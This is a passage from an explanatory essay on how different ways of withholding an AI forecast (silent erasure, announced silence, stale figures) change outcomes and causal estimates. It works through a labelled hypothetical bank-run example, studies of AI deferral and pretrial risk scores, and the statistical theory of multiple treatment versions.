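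Another way to withhold a forecast is to have a programme that exists but never answers. Bengio and colleagues define the risk of a single release by comparing it with abstaining on that one question while the system continues to answer others. To judge a whole deployment, they compare it with a system that abstains on every question. Users would soon notice that such a system never answers. In *Oracle paper*, an online discussion of the erasure design, one participant suggests that the oracle should assume people will ignore all its future answers, not just the current one. The reply is that such a world would probably contain "very frustrated behaviours" from the user, and the oracle's answers would describe that world.

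### How the outcome comes to differ

Readers may infer something from silence. Suppose a depositor thinks that one bank in 50 is in trouble, and that the supervisor announces silence about half of the troubled banks but only 5% of the healthy ones. After an announcement, the depositor's probability that this bank is in trouble is

(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

The announcement has raised the depositor's estimate from 2% to 17%, although nobody has read a forecast. If the depositor thought the supervisor fell silent equally often about healthy and troubled banks, the estimate would stay at 2%. Real readers may be less suspicious than this depositor, since Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found many people insufficiently sceptical about information that others held back. In the British case, LBC's *OBR to deliver forecast in coming weeks*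 reported that the missing forecast was one of the things troubling the City, London's financial centre. Investors were also worried about the tax cuts, so the episode can't show how much the missing forecast added to their concern.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) proposes that an oracle should report a set of probabilities when its answer affects the outcome. For simple questions, the set is an interval from a "no-information baseline" to a probability that remains correct once the oracle has announced it. The paper takes the baseline from people's reaction to an empty answer, which it interprets as a refusal to answer, but it overlooks that people can infer something from a refusal. Suppose the chance of a bank run were 2% when depositors heard nothing and 8% when they heard a refusal, and the upper end of the interval were 10%. The oracle would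 then report either 2–10% or 8–10%, depending on which counted as the baseline.

Readers may also turn to another source. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting an erased question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. The first oracle would report E(F | first erased), whereas its users want E(F | both erased). The bank example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose that the second oracle's answer has the same effect as the first one's would have had, and that the second has a 1% chance of erasure. With a 10% chance of a run after publication and a 2% chance after silent erasure, the first oracle should report

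0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 2% = 9.92%

although the chance of a run if nobody reads any forecast is 2%. *What is the risk of asking a counterfactual oracle*, an online post, describes a case in which asking twice does no harm. A person will succeed at something unless an oracle predicts failure. Both oracles then predict success, and the person succeeds with or without hearing the prediction. This works because the second answer would not change the outcome, as it would for the bank.

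Some readers take a default action without inferring anything from the missing forecast. A company might require its treasurer to move money out of any bank that has no current official forecast. Bengio and colleagues state that their measure of risk assumes nothing happens by default when the system abstains. They add that cases where abstaining is itself risky need separate analysis. *Contest* (2019), an online competition for good questions to put to oracles, suggests that entrants describe how users would behave if they did not see the answer. In its example, funders commit to supporting two randomly chosen AI safety teams if an erasure occurs, and to comparing them after a year. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently do better. The answer depends on this commitment, because without it nobody would fund and compare the teams.

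Readers who see an old figure may keep an outdated belief. This could make a run more or less likely, since an old forecast of 1% might reassure depositors and an old forecast of 20% might frighten them.

Finally, staff may act because they saw the request. They might take it as a sign of trouble and telephone the bank, which might then raise cash, and deleting the answer would not undo the call. Scoring an erased answer can also require action. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure. Perhaps nobody would have tried it if the question had not been asked.

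### The bank example completed

The bank example can now include the chance of a run under each of five ways of withholding the forecast. As before, the chance is 10% if the supervisor publishes the forecast, and all the numbers are invented.

| Way of withholding, k | Pr[Y(withheld, k) = 1] | Effect of publishing, in percentage points | Reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never requested | 2% | +8 | Depositors see an empty page, as in most months |
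| Silent erasure | 2% | +8 | Depositors see the same empty page, and staff do not act on the request |
| Old figure left on display | 3% | +7 | A few depositors take an old forecast of 5% for a current one |
| Programme never existed | 6% | +4 | Depositors have no official forecasts to steady them when rumours spread |
| Announced silence | 8% | +2 | Depositors suspect that the supervisor is hiding bad news |

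The reason for the 6% has a parallel in the British case. Civil Service World's *Treasury refuses to publish OBR forecast alongside emergency minibudget* reported the argument that the OBR's forecasts "provide reassurance and confidence" to markets and investors. If so, markets without any such forecasts would be more nervous in general, not only in a month when one was missing.

Never requesting the forecast and silently erasing it satisfy treatment-variation irrelevance in its probabilistic form, because both give the same chance of a run. The supervisor could treat them as a single treatment, "depositors see an empty page", under which the chance of a run is 2%. But the condition fails for withholding in general, because the chance of a run may be anywhere from 2% to 8% depending on how the forecast is withheld. If an AI system is asked how likely a run would be "if the forecast were withheld",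 it could answer 2% or 8%, and either answer would be right for one way of withholding and wrong for another.

In this example, publishing raises the risk of a run whichever alternative the supervisor compares it with, though the size of the increase varies. If publication were less alarming, and the chance of a run after it were 5%, publishing would raise the risk by 3 percentage points compared with silent erasure but lower it by 3 compared with announced silence. Two supervisors could then disagree about whether publishing was dangerous simply because they had different alternatives in mind.

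The table has no rows for showing a fixed default, delaying the forecast or delivering it to only some readers. Each would need several rows, because the figures depend on which default the supervisor shows, how long the delay lasts or who receives the forecast.

The two figures of 2% could also match by accident. Suppose staff phone the bank after seeing the request, which makes a run less likely, but word of the call gets out and makes a run more likely by the same amount. The chance of a run would still be 2%, but the two effects might not cancel for another bank. The match is more reliable if the request affects neither the bank nor its depositors.

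A coarse enough question has the same answer in every row. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a short list of safe answers, such as "yes" and "no". People always read its answer, so Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had returned a blank. "Is a run more likely than not?" is such a question, since the answer is "no" at 2%, 8% and 10%. But that answer doesn't tell a supervisor how much publishing the forecast adds to the risk.

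### Two hard cases

The way a forecast is withheld can matter even if no reader would have acted on the forecast. Suppose the system forecasts a 2% chance of a run, and depositors who saw this figure would leave their money where it was. Compared with silent erasure, publishing the forecast has no effect, because the chance of a run is 2% either way. But depositors who read only that there will be no forecast this month don't know that the missing figure was unremarkable, so the chance of a run may still rise to 8%. Compared with announced silence, publishing would then lower the risk by 6 percentage points. The ways of withholding have the same effect only if depositors would also ignore whatever they see in the forecast's place, and if nothing else about the bank differs.

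In the other case, the reader cannot tell whether a forecast was silently erased or nobody asked for one. The bank's page is empty either way, so depositors who act on what they can see will act the same way. If the request can affect a run only through depositors, the chance of a run must also be the same, whatever depositors think an empty page means. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle needs occasional erasures, and depositors who knew of them might suspect that an empty page concealed a warning. But they would be just as suspicious in a month when the supervisor had not asked for a forecast. Their suspicion might raise the chance of a run from 2% to 3% in both situations.

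A difference can remain if the request affects the bank in some other way, such as when staff telephone the bank. It can also remain if people or other AI systems anticipate the request and its answer and act on what they expect, since deleting the answer does not prevent this. Depositors may also learn of the request later, from a leak or a ruling like the one that released the OBR's note, but this matters for a run within the month only if they learn of it before the month ends.

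## Evidence that the manner of withholding matters

The figures in the bank example are invented, but in many real experiments some people do not receive a piece of information. Most of these experiments use only one way of not giving it to them. A few use two, and the choice between them sometimes changes the result. The difference was 3.5 percentage points in a study of people labelling photographs, and about 11 points on one measure in a study of clinicians treating breathless patients. In none of the experiments below did researchers withhold the same AI forecast of a future event in several ways.

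### Told nothing, or told something else

Economists use information-provision experiments to learn how beliefs affect decisions. They ask people what they expect, give a randomly chosen group a relevant figure, and then record what everyone believes and does. Vilfort and Zhang (2023), in *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*, distinguish two kinds of control group. A passive control group receives no information. Jäger and others, for example, told some German workers the average wage of similar workers and told the rest nothing. An active control group receives different information from the treatment group. Roth and Wohlfart, for example, gave some American households an optimistic forecaster's probability of a recession and others a pessimistic forecaster's, so both groups received a forecast.

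The way a forecast is withheld matters partly because any figure can draw attention to a subject or give people a number to anchor on. A 2018 survey of about 24,500 Americans measured such an effect. The researchers randomly divided respondents into nine groups. One group read the Federal Reserve's forecast that inflation would be 1.9% that year, another read nothing, and a third read an irrelevant fact, that the US population had grown by 2% over three years. The forecast lowered people's expected inflation by 1.07 percentage points compared with reading nothing, but the population figure alone lowered it by 0.22 points. Compared with reading the population figure, the forecast's effect was therefore about 0.85 points, a fifth smaller. The effect of the population figure had disappeared three months later.

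The two controls can also give different answers when there are no side effects, because the usual statistical method, two-stage least squares (TSLS), does not count everyone equally. Balla-Elliott (2023), in *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments*, works out the weights. With an active control, a person's weight is proportional to

learning rate × (high figure − low figure)

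where the learning rate is the fraction of the way that the person moves from their earlier belief towards a new figure. With a passive control, in one common analysis, the weight is proportional to

learning rate × (figure − earlier belief)²

Suppose Anna and Ben both have money in the supervisor's bank, and both move their estimate of the chance of a run halfway towards any figure they read. Anna already thinks the chance is 9%, and withdraws $300 for each percentage point her estimate rises. Ben thinks it is 2%, and withdraws $100 for each point. The supervisor publishes a forecast of 10%. If the control group reads nothing, Anna's weight in the estimate is 0.5 × 1² = 0.5 and Ben's is 0.5 × 8² = 32, so the estimated effect of one point of belief is about $103. If the control group reads a forecast of 4%, both have a weight of 0.5 × 6 = 3, and the estimated effect is $200.

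Balla-Elliott reanalysed six published studies with a method that weights everyone equally. In five of them the average effect was larger than the standard estimate, and in two it was more than twice as large. The suggested reason is that people whose decisions depend heavily on a belief have usually informed themselves already, so new information moves them little. The six studies include both kinds of control, so the reanalysis is evidence about the weights but doesn't directly compare the controls. Vilfort and Zhang add that some common analyses with a passive control give certain people negative weight. When they corrected this in a study of firms' expectations, the estimates for three outcomes shrank to between one-third and two-thirds of their original size.

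### How people read silence

In these experiments the researchers decide who goes without information, whereas in disclosure experiments a person who has the information decides whether to share it. To apply the classical argument about such choices to the bank, suppose the forecast is 2%, 5% or 10% and the supervisor wants to reassure depositors. A supervisor with a forecast of 2% will publish it. Depositors who understand this will take silence to mean 5% or 10%, so a supervisor with 5% does better to publish too. That leaves only 10%, so depositors who are sceptical enough would treat announced silence exactly like the worst forecast.

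Jin and colleagues tested this reasoning in a game where senders had private information and receivers had to act without it unless the sender disclosed it. Senders disclosed favourable information and held back unfavourable information. How much they held back depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Receivers who had not had repeated feedback were not sceptical enough of silence. If feedback makes depositors more sceptical, an announced silence could alarm them less in the first month than after several silences that preceded trouble, and the 8% chance of a run in the bank example would change. The game does not compare ways of withholding, since the sender always chooses the silence.

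### Risk scores that judges did not see

Trials of algorithmic advice usually compare people who see a score with people who don't. The alternative available to the second group varies between trials, even trials of the same score. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates whether a person under arrest will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime if released before trial. Researchers have tested it on judges in two American states.

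The Wisconsin trial ran for 30 months in Dane County between 2017 and 2019. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), court staff calculated the score in every case, but put it in the judge's files only when the case number was even. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), judges without the score still had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes statements from the defence about the person's job, family and time in the area, or from the prosecution about the person's criminal history. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that judges who saw the PSA's recommendations agreed with them about 5.6 percentage points more often than judges who did not, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true difference is probably between 2 and 10 points.

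The 5.6 points measure the effect of including a score in the file rather than leaving it out, in a court where the same judges regularly see scores. Judges may have learned from the even-numbered cases which defendants tend to score high, and used this in the odd-numbered ones. If so, a comparison with a court that had never had the PSA would show a larger effect. Because the case number determined whether the judge received a score, a missing score revealed nothing about the defendant.

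"Not shown" meant something different in Utah. *Triage Score* (2026) explains that the researchers randomised by defendant, so a person whose score the judge did not receive stayed in that group for any later arrest. The judge made the first release decision from paper files, without a live hearing. The files held the charges and the police affidavit, and the judge could also search criminal records online. A judge without a score could compensate by searching more thoroughly, which is one way that withholding a forecast can lead readers to another source.

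A trial can also withhold a score from people who act on a list that the score helped to produce. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a trial in Johnson County, Kansas, in which a model calculated everyone's risk each month. The researchers gave a crisis response team 100 names from the high, medium and low risk tiers, but did not reveal anyone's tier or rank, so that the team would give everyone the same attention. Because the list mixed all three tiers, being on it did not mark a person as high-risk.

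Each of these trials can estimate the effect of its own comparison, but because none varied how the score was hidden, they cannot show whether hiding it another way would have changed the result.

### "AI model deferred"

Some AI systems withhold a prediction when they are likely to be wrong and leave the decision to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction, deferral or abstention. Developers often evaluate such systems by simulation, combining the AI's answers on the cases it keeps with answers people gave on their own. The simulation assumes that people who learn that the AI has deferred behave as they would without AI.

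Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. They recruited 198 people online and asked each to judge whether 80 images contained an animal. The AI had deferred on all 80, though the participants did not know that. Each participant saw 20 images with no message, 20 with a message that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both. The researchers chose images on which the AI was right exactly half the time. The table shows how often people were right. The figures for images with a prediction are calculated from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report.

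| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Message that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The left-hand column contains the closest real counterpart to silent erasure and announced silence. In both cells the AI had made a prediction that nobody saw. People did 3.5 points better when they learned that the AI had deferred, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the message to mean that the image was difficult and concentrated harder.

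Showing the prediction alone lowered accuracy by about 2 points compared with saying nothing, and by 5 to 6 points compared with announcing a deferral. The size of the harm therefore depends on the alternative, as does the effect of publishing in the bank example. But here the prediction could change only people's answers, not whether an animal was in the photograph, and Bondi and colleagues do not expect the pattern to hold for other data or other kinds of user.

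It did not hold for clinicians. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners to decide on paper how to treat patients, using real cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of them or none, and each disease has its own treatment. The clinicians treated three patients before they saw the AI tool and then six with it. For 125 clinicians, the tool always displayed a prediction for every disease. For the other 134, it replaced the predictions that were likely to mislead with the words "the model defers to you" and displayed the rest. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and deliberately included some correct ones,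 about 11% of those withheld, because no real system would choose perfectly.

The results below cover only the diseases for which the AI's prediction was likely to mislead.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

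Withholding the wrong predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the missed ones. Clinicians missed 42% of needed treatments when they read that the model had deferred, about as many as when they saw the wrong prediction and 11 percentage points more than when they had no AI. The fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

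The clinicians had no good reason to read anything into the deferral, since they had to confirm before continuing that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some took a deferral to mean that the disease was absent, or that the diseases with a visible prediction came to mind more easily. Experience with such tools may reduce the problem. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used one in their practice and by only 2 among those who had. However, the study was too small to compare these groups reliably, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

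The cases without AI always came first, so some of the 11 points could reflect tiredness, or the mere presence of a tool that showed predictions for the patient's other diseases. The study also has no condition in which the prediction disappears without a message. It compares withholding a prediction with a message to a situation close to having no programme at all, whereas Bondi and colleagues compare it to leaving an unexplained blank. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, but together they make it hard to predict whether announcing that a prediction has been withheld will help or do harm.

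Withholding some advice can also change how people respond to the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make personal finance decisions. The AI advised some participants on every decision and others on only some, and the researchers told the second group that it advised selectively. They chose the silent cases at random, kept the quality of the advice the same, and never told participants whether their decisions were right. People who considered themselves expert accepted more of the advice when the AI was sometimes silent, apparently because they found it less tiring to weigh each recommendation against their own judgement. Those who did not tended to accept less. Because the effects run in opposite directions, an average over all participants would hide much of them.

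For the bank, this means withholding a forecast in March might change how depositors react to one in April. A single-month comparison of ways to withhold forecasts would miss that effect.

### The neutral prediction assumption

The assumption that silence is equivalent to having no AI also has a formal version. A hospital may have run a trial of one model and now want to know how patients would fare with a newer one, without running another trial. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, calculate upper and lower limits for the new model's effect from the old trial's data. One of their assumptions is that there is a "neutral prediction", such as a deferral to the doctor, after which a patient's outcome does not depend on how good the model is:

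Y(neutral, m) = Y(neutral, m′)

Here m and m′ are any two levels of model performance, and the patient's true diagnosis stays the same. The intuition is that a doctor who receives a neutral prediction "behaves as if there were no model at all". Researchers can then treat the trial's control group, which had no model, as a group whose model always deferred. If the new model would defer on a patient, they can use the outcomes of similar control patients.

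Treatment-variation irrelevance, applied to withheld advice, assumes that a patient's outcome would be the same with no model, a good model that defers, or a poor model that defers. Researchers can test this in part by taking two models from the same trial, finding the patients on whom both gave the neutral prediction, and comparing average outcomes under each model among patients with the same diagnosis. If the averages differ by more than chance allows, the assumption is false. If they match, it may still fail for individual patients or for later models. Zhang and colleagues' method works without the assumption but may then give wider limits.

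In Jabbour and colleagues' study, which comes close to this test, clinicians behaved differently after a deferral than they did with no model. A hospital relying on the assumption would have predicted that clinicians would miss 31 of every 100 needed treatments after a deferral, but they missed 42. This is evidence against the assumption for only one tool, and it concerns decisions on paper, not patient outcomes.

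Zhang and colleagues' method also requires that the prediction not affect the true label. That requirement is reasonable for a diagnosis, but it rules out forecasts of a bank run.

### The trial that would compare them

A direct test would need an event that readers can cause or prevent, an AI forecast of it, and several ways of withholding that forecast. Researchers could run one with groups of ten people who each have real money in a simulated bank, which fails if too many of them withdraw. An AI system would forecast the chance of a run for every group, and the researchers would randomly assign each group to read the forecast, an empty page, a notice that no forecast will appear, or an old figure.

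Researchers would have to assign whole groups to each treatment, because one depositor's withdrawal affects the others. Each group should play only once at first, since earlier silences may change how people react to later ones. A second stage with repeated rounds could then measure that change. A notice that the researchers withheld the forecast by drawing lots is a different treatment from a notice that gives no reason, so each should have its own treatment arm.

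Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, give a formula that helps to decide how large such a trial should be. They designed it for experiments that assign different predictions at random, but it fits any two groups with a yes-or-no outcome. If the chances of the outcome are α₀ and α₁, the number of cases needed in each group is

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

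where 3.841 is the usual threshold for statistical significance at the 5% level. For the bank example's 2% after silent erasure and 8% after announced silence, N is about 100 groups. A trial of that size would still miss the difference about half the time, because the formula gives the point at which a typical result only just reaches significance. Twice as many groups, or 2,000 people for each way of withholding, would be safer.

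Smaller differences are much harder to detect. The formula gives about 1,900 groups for distinguishing a 2% chance of a run from a 3% chance, and a reliable trial would need nearly 40,000 people for each way of withholding. A fairly small trial could therefore show whether announced silence is much worse than an empty page. If researchers found no difference between two other ways of withholding, they could conclude only that any difference was too small for their trial to detect.

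## Averaging over several ways of withholding

Without a trial like that, a supervisor who wants to know the chance of a run when no forecast appears will probably turn to past records. These may show whether the supervisor published a forecast but not what depositors saw when there was none. VanderWeele and Hernan worked out what an estimate from such records means when a treatment has several versions. Their examples come from medicine and public health, so applying the theory to forecasts extends it.

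### An average that matches no version

Suppose the records contain 1,000 cases in which the supervisor withheld a forecast, all for banks in the same condition as the one in the example. The figures are invented, and each way of withholding carries the same chance of a run as earlier.

| Way of withholding | Cases | Chance of a run | Expected runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced silence | 700 | 8% | 56 |
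| Old figure left on display | 200 | 3% | 6 |
| Silent erasure | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 6.4% | 64 |

An analyst who sees only the bottom row will put the chance of a run without a forecast at 6.4%. The same figure comes from weighting each version by its share of the cases:

0.7 × 8% + 0.2 × 3% + 0.1 × 2% = 6.4%

Publishing the forecast raises the chance of a run to 10%, an increase of 2, 7 or 8 percentage points depending on how the supervisor would otherwise withhold it. Averaging over the ways of withholding gives an increase of 3.6 points, which is not the effect for any of them.

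If the supervisor had announced silence in 10% of cases, left an old figure up in 20% and silently erased the forecast in 70%, the average would be 2.8% and the effect of publishing would be 7.2 points. The depositors and banks are the same in both calculations. An AI system with no information about how the supervisor withheld each forecast would estimate 6.4% if it learned from the first set of records and 2.8% if it learned from the second.

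### Why the usual estimate is a weighted average

To state the result generally, let D be 1 if the supervisor publishes and 0 if not, as before. Let K be the version, here the way the supervisor withholds the forecast, and let C be what the records show about the bank's condition, such as its cash reserves.

The result requires no confounding of the version. Among banks with the same C, those that received version k must be as prone to a run under version k as the others would have been. In symbols, Y(withheld, k) is independent of K given C. The condition fails if, for example, the supervisor announces silence mainly about banks in trouble and C does not include the signs of trouble.

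*Constructed measures and causal inference* (VanderWeele, 2020), a paper about psychological scales, derives the result in four steps. Among banks with the same value of C, w(k) is the share of withheld forecasts that the supervisor withheld in way k. Each line below equals the one before it.

1. Pr[Y = 1 | D = 0, C] = Σ Pr[Y = 1 | K = k, D = 0, C] × w(k). The overall rate of runs is the average of the rates for each version, weighted by how common each version is. This is ordinary arithmetic, as in the table.
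2. = Σ Pr[Y = 1 | K = k, C] × w(k). Once we know how the supervisor withheld the forecast, the label "withheld" adds no information about a run.
3. = Σ Pr[Y(withheld, k) = 1 | K = k, C] × w(k). By consistency, a bank that received version k shows its potential outcome under version k.
4. = Σ Pr[Y(withheld, k) = 1 | C] × w(k). With no confounding of the version, the banks that received version k are a fair sample of all banks with that C.

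The sums run over all versions k. If banks differ in C, the analyst averages the last line over the values of C, weighting each value by how common it is.

The first line contains only recorded quantities and the last contains potential outcomes, so the usual estimate has a causal meaning. VanderWeele describes it as the result of a hypothetical randomised trial. In a trial of forecasts, one group of banks would have their forecasts published. For each bank in the other group, the supervisor would choose a way of withholding at random, with probabilities that match the past record for similar banks. With the first set of records, the difference between the groups would be 3.6 points.

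VanderWeele applies the same reading to obesity. A British study of 3.6 million people found that, among those who had never smoked, the death rate was 21% higher at a BMI of 30 than at a BMI of 25. If the study adjusted for everything that affects both how people live and their risk of death, 21% is the difference we would expect between two groups in a hypothetical trial. Each person in one group would receive a life history drawn at random from those that actually led to a BMI of 30, and each person in the other would receive one drawn from those that led to 25. This partly answers Hernán and Taubman, because it gives the estimate a meaning. But the estimate compares two mixtures of diet, exercise and illness, and calling that "the effect of obesity" would require a long explanation.

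### The mix belongs to a place and time

The theory can also give Y(withheld) a single value for each bank. VanderWeele and Hernan define the outcome under a treatment as the outcome under whichever version the person would have received:

Y(withheld) = Y(withheld, K(withheld))

Here K(withheld) is the way the supervisor would have withheld this forecast. The definition works only if there is a fact about what the supervisor would have done. There might be one if the office has an established routine, but a supervisor who has never withheld a forecast may have no particular way of doing so.

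VanderWeele and Hernan call a treatment together with a particular version of it a "regime", and a treatment together with the rule that selects the version, which may be unknown, a "policy". The 6.4% describes a policy. A company treasurer who has no say in how the supervisor withholds forecasts may want this figure, just as a patient who can't choose the surgeon wants to know the average result of surgery at that hospital. The supervisor can choose how to withhold forecasts, and so needs a separate figure for each way of doing so.

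An average can lead the supervisor to the wrong choice. Suppose the chance of a run after publication were 5%. With the first set of records, publishing seems to lower the risk by 1.4 points, so the supervisor might decide always to publish, but silent erasure would bring the risk down to 2%. VanderWeele and Hernan warn that a treatment can do better than the control on average even though a rarely used version of the control would do better than the treatment. With the second set of records, the average would instead show publishing raising the risk by 2.2 points.

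The mix also depends on what the analyst counts as withholding. The 1,000 cases leave out months in which the supervisor never asked for a forecast. Adding 9,000 such months for banks in the same condition, each with a 2% chance of a run, would lower the average from 6.4% to about 2.4%.

For these reasons, an average from one place may be wrong in another, even if the people in both would react identically. Hernán and VanderWeele discussed this problem in 2011 for compound treatments, meaning treatments with several versions. Goetghebeur and colleagues add that the effect in new settings may be hard to predict. Even an identical mix of versions doesn't guarantee an identical average, because average effects can also vary from one run of a study to the next, as Bynum and colleagues point out.

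There is evidence that the mix can account for much of a difference between groups. Job Corps, an American training programme, raises men's earnings more than women's. Heiler and Knaus (2021), in *Effect or Treatment Heterogeneity?*, found that women in the programme train more often for lower-paid service jobs and men for higher-paid craft jobs. When they calculated the effects as if both had received the same mix of vocational training, the gap shrank by 73%. Their calculation assumes the data include everything that affects both the type of training and earnings.

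The same confusion could arise with forecasts. Suppose the supervisor in one country withholds forecasts in the proportions of the first set of records, and the supervisor in another uses those of the second. Publishing appears to raise the chance of a run by 3.6 points in the first country and 7.2 in the second, so an analyst might conclude that depositors in the second are more nervous. Heiler and Knaus would use the same mix for both countries. If the countries have the same number of cases, that mix is 40% announced silence, 20% old figures and 40% silent erasure. The chance of a run when forecasts are withheld is then 4.6%, and publishing adds 5.4 points in both countries.

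This repair requires records of the versions. An analyst who has them can weight the separate chances of 8%, 3% and 2% by the mix of versions in a new country, or by a mix that the supervisor is planning there. VanderWeele and Hernan give an example in which the plan must be specified in detail. To get everyone to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day, a programme could have people below that level exercise for exactly 30 minutes, or it could assign each of them a duration drawn at random from those of similar people who already do 30 or more. Both programmes fit the description, but they may prevent different numbers of heart attacks.

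The weights are well behaved here because the treatment is a simple choice between publishing and withholding. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (Caetano, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) studies treatments that add up several activities, such as the time children spend on homework, music and sport. Even under random assignment, the weights behind the estimated effect of one more unit are not unique and can be negative. Suppose homework raises a test score by 10 points and music and sport raise it by 1 each. If the children with one activity all do homework and those with two all do music and sport, the second activity appears to lower the score by 8 points. In the paper's data on children's skills, some estimates placed at least 30–40% of their weight on comparisons in which one activity rises while another falls. Estimates without those comparisons were about twice as large. The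 same could happen to an analyst who counts how many forecasts a supervisor withheld each year. A year with two silent erasures might be safer than a year with one announced silence, and withholding an additional forecast would then seem to make banks safer.

### Version confounding

The 1,000 cases all concerned banks in the same condition. Now suppose the records also include 500 announced silences about banks already in difficulty, each with a 20% chance of a run. These add 100 expected runs, so the average risk over all 1,500 cases is about 10.9%. Publishing would then seem to lower the example bank's risk of a run by 0.9 points, whereas the comparison with similar banks gives a rise of 3.6 points. The usual remedy for confounding is to compare banks in the same condition, but this works only if the records describe their condition well enough.

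Confounding can also come from something that affects the outcome only through the treatment and its version. VanderWeele and Hernan illustrate this with two surgeons and two health plans that each cover half the patients. Without surgery, every patient has a 50% chance of the outcome, which we can take to be recovery. Surgery by the first surgeon raises that chance to 70%, and surgery by the second raises it to 90%. On plan A, 20% of patients have surgery, and the first surgeon operates on 42% of them. On plan B, 60% have surgery, and the first surgeon operates on 72% of them.

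If everyone had surgery, 57% of patients would go to the first surgeon and 78.6% of all patients would recover, so the effect of surgery is 28.6 points. But three-quarters of the patients who have surgery are on plan B. As a result, 64.5% of surgery patients go to the first surgeon and only 77.1% recover, so the simple comparison gives 27.1 points.

VanderWeele and Hernan call the 27.1 biased, which it is as an estimate of what would happen if everyone had surgery. By the four steps above, it is also the correct effect of surgery with the mix of surgeons that surgical patients actually had. The 28.6 is for a different mix, and estimating it requires that the treatment be unconfounded, meaning that Y(surgery) is independent of whether the patient had surgery, given C and W. Here W stands for causes of treatment and version that affect the outcome only through them, such as the health plan.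 For forecasts, W might be the regional office responsible for a bank, if offices differ both in how often they publish and in how they withhold.

If the supervisor decided at random whether to publish, nothing could influence both that decision and the version, so a simple comparison would give the average effect even if nobody recorded the versions. But staff would still choose how to withhold each forecast and might announce silence more often about weak banks, so a comparison of announced silence with silent erasure would not be sound.

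The theory is easier to apply when one side of the comparison has a single version. Donated livers vary in quality, but *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources*, a paper on liver transplants, holds that there are "no variations in 'non-treatment'". Forecasts are closer to the reverse, since the supervisor has one usual way of publishing and several of withholding. We can therefore treat withholding as the treatment and publishing as the control. VanderWeele and Hernan prove that an analyst can then estimate the effect of the treatment on those who received it without any data on versions or on W. For the bank supervisor, this effect is how much withholding a forecast changed the risk in the months when it was withheld. The analyst still has to adjust for the condition of the banks, and the estimate applies only to those months and their mix of ways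 of withholding.

### When nobody recorded the version

An analyst can therefore estimate an average without knowing which versions occurred, but it is hard to say what it is an average of. VanderWeele points out that without this knowledge we can't describe the hypothetical trial precisely or carry it out, and we can't judge whether the analyst has adjusted for everything that affects both version and outcome. He adds that the meaning of the estimate changes with C. A study of BMI that adjusts for exercise, for example, compares only life histories with the same amount of exercise.

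Yoshikawa and Kawano (2026), in *Identification and Estimation under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, try to recover the separate effects anyway. They treat the outcomes within each treatment group as a blend of bell curves, one for each hidden version. The centre of each curve depends on the recorded characteristics. An algorithm estimates how likely each person is to belong to each curve, refits the curves using those probabilities, and repeats until the fit stops improving. The analyst can then compare the curves as if they were versions.

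This requires a further assumption, which Yoshikawa and Kawano call causal alignment. Each curve must correspond to one or more real versions, and versions that share a curve must give each person the same outcome. A curve could instead reflect some unrecorded difference between people, and the outcomes alone can't rule this out. The simulations use data built to satisfy the assumption, so they do not test it.

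The method would be little help with the bank records, which show only whether a run occurred. A total of 64 runs in 1,000 cases looks the same whether the banks faced three different risks or all faced a risk of 6.4%. Records of how much money depositors withdrew would be more informative, because different ways of withholding might produce visibly separate clusters. The supervisor could far more easily write down what appeared on the website each month.

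### How large the error could be

An analyst without version data can still ask how far hidden versions might have shifted the result. Knaeble and colleagues, whose golf example appeared earlier, answer this in two stages. They compare the probability of the outcome when the treatment comes about naturally, as when a golfer putts because the ball has landed on the green, with its probability when somebody imposes the treatment. Let ψ be the average difference between treated and untreated in the natural case, and τ the average difference under intervention. If consistency holds, ψ and τ are equal.

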